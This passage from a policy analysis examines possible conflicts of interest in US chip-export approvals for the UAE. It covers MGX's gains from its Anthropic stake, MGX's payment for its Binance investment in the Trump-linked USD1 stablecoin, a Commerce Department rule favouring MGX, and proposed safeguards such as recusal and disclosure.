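It is harder to tell whether the investment has stayed purely financial. Anthropic's founders keep control through a special class of share, so outside shareholders have little formal power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. This protects the company against a vote by MGX, but the founders could still take a large investor's wishes into account.

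The limit also has a gap, because a fund can spend its profits on data centres. MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic when Anthropic's shares began trading in New York in November 2026, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). If MGX sold its shares at that price, the gain alone would cover two-thirds of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes how MGX already backs both data centres and rival developers. Anthropic's success may help pay for the kind of project that Amodei opposes, though a fund as rich as MGX could probably find the money elsewhere.

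Anthropic needs Gulf capital less than it did in 2025. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, which raised another $81.3 billion. Together, those sums are well above the $100 billion that Amodei hoped to raise in the Middle East. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to compute, so it may need large investors again. If it does, the memo's main argument will still apply, and Anthropic will still be tempted to be lenient with those investors' governments.

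Anthropic's choice of investors doesn't follow regime type. The UAE and Qatar are monarchies without competitive national elections, like Saudi Arabia, whose money Anthropic refused. National security could justify treating Saudi Arabia differently, but Anthropic has not published a test for deciding which Gulf funds are acceptable.

### The Trump family's crypto company

The possible conflict in the US government involves World Liberty Financial, a crypto company affiliated with President Trump's family. It issues USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar). MGX used USD1 to pay for its $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, according to the CNBC story *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

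The payment benefited World Liberty even though the $2 billion was meant for Binance. A buyer of stablecoins gives the issuer a dollar for each token. The issuer keeps the dollars in reserve, usually in safe assets such as short-term government debt, and earns the interest. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million a year before costs. The income would stop if Binance exchanged the tokens for dollars. The purchase also gave the newly launched token a large amount of business at once.

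*The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. That May, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, and about two weeks later Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the announcement of the US-UAE technology agreement. G42 received its first large chip approval in November 2025 and its exemption from licences in July 2026.

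BIS also wrote in the July rule, published in the Federal Register, that it "intends to favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. The rule gives no reason for this promise and includes no similar one for any other applicant.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt" on the day it became public. She cited President Trump's financial disclosure and said he had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake, out of $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in the previous year. She wanted Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler to testify about the rule, and joined other Senate Democrats in calling for hearings on whether Emirati investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the arrangement "smells like it could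 be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

The White House denied any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The Commerce Department attributed the UAE's new status to its defence partnership with the United States and its support in the war against Iran.

The claims in this dispute have quite different support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| MGX paid for its Binance investment in USD1 | Established, and reported by CNBC as fact |
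| A company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty | A newspaper investigation, which Warren treats as established |
| Trump gained $263 million in connection with that deal | Warren's account of the president's financial disclosure |
| BIS promised to treat MGX's applications favourably | The text of the rule |
| The payments led to the promise | An inference from timing and from who benefited |

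CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty had influenced it. This is only weak evidence against the accusation, because officials who had acted for that reason would be unlikely to say so in the rule. The history of the policy is stronger evidence. Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024 and the Biden administration made the UAE a Major Defense Partner that September, both before the reported purchase of the World Liberty stake. The UAE then supported the United States in a war, and a president with no crypto business might well have rewarded it too.

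The war explains the UAE's new country group better than it explains the promise to MGX. If BIS wanted to thank an ally, it could have approved MGX by name, as it did G42, or let the company apply like any other. Perhaps officials thought that MGX, as an investor, needed chips less often than G42 did. Even if nobody was paid, the review was flawed because BIS announced which way it was leaning before it had seen the applications.

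### War support and investment as stated reasons

Much of the bargaining over chips is public. BIS cited the UAE's war support and investment as reasons for the July rule, and the UAE promised matching investment in American data centres. According to The Jerusalem Post, experts thought the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

Emirati officials had asked for such an exchange. Sheikh Tahnoon and others lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began. They pointed to India, which gained better trade terms after the United States made it a major defence partner in 2016.

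Governments routinely trade favours, and rewarding an ally isn't improper. The open bargain differs from the World Liberty payments because the benefits go to the country and voters can judge whether it was worthwhile. But it can still distort a review. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that help with Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure, and investment doesn't show this either.

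A government that pays for access with investment is also harder to refuse later. If inspectors found chips missing from an Emirati site, the administration would have to weigh the breach against data centres being built in American states with Emirati money. Officials might then prefer a quiet warning to a public penalty.

G42's plan to become an American company could give a new group of investors an interest in whether it keeps its exemption. Several people told *The Wall Street Journal* that US investors would own most of the company. BIS has to decide on the exemption by April 2027, and its decision could greatly affect the value of G42's shares. A reviewer would want to know who had bought shares and whether any of them had ties to the officials deciding.

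### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

#### Recusal

A federal criminal law requires most executive branch officials to recuse themselves, meaning they take no part in a matter, when it would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The law would cover Lutnick and Kessler but not the president, and it doesn't extend to businesses that belong to an official's adult children. Even if none of the three officials involved in approving Emirati companies under the July rule had a stake in World Liberty, the president, whose family has one, could still dismiss them.

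Recusal is also difficult inside a developer because many employees own shares, so almost everyone who might review an Emirati contract gains if an Emirati fund invests at a high price. A developer could ask an outside panel, paid a fixed fee, to review state customers whose governments are also investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have such a panel.

#### Written reasons

Officials who must explain a decision find it harder to base it on reasons they can't admit. BIS published its reasons for how it treated the UAE as a country, but it gave none for its promise to MGX or for choosing G42 and Core42. The rule also doesn't mention giving applicants an explanation. OpenAI keeps its precedents for security customers internal, so an outsider could not compare its treatment of an investor's government with its treatment of other governments.

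#### Separate sales and review staff

A seller who also vets buyers will tend to find them acceptable. The US Commerce Department promotes AI exports as well as reviewing licence applications, which gives it a reason to want more approvals. Other departments help review ordinary applications, which is a partial safeguard, but a buyer on the UAE's approved list skips that review.

OpenAI's government partnerships staff helped draft the principles for security customers, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the people who negotiate a contract can also approve the customer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, is meant to protect the company's public mission, but Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust oversees the company as a whole, and nothing public suggests that it reviews individual customers.

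#### Disclosure

Disclosure lets others notice a conflict that the people involved have ignored. Warren's figures came from the president's mandatory annual financial report, which appeared more than seven months after G42 received its first chip approval. A report filed within days of a large foreign payment would be more useful to Congress while a decision was still pending.

Anthropic now has to disclose more than OpenAI because its shares trade publicly. American securities law generally requires investors to report a holding of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares. In a company worth $1 trillion, a fund could own almost $50 billion of shares without reaching that threshold. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, but while it remains private, outsiders depend on leaks to learn who is investing.

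A developer could go further by publishing, with every large government contract, what that government's funds own in the company and whether the two sides are discussing more investment. It could also refuse to sign such contracts while negotiating an investment with the same government. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to leave the UAE funds out of its autumn funding round or wait until the round closed before signing in Abu Dhabi.
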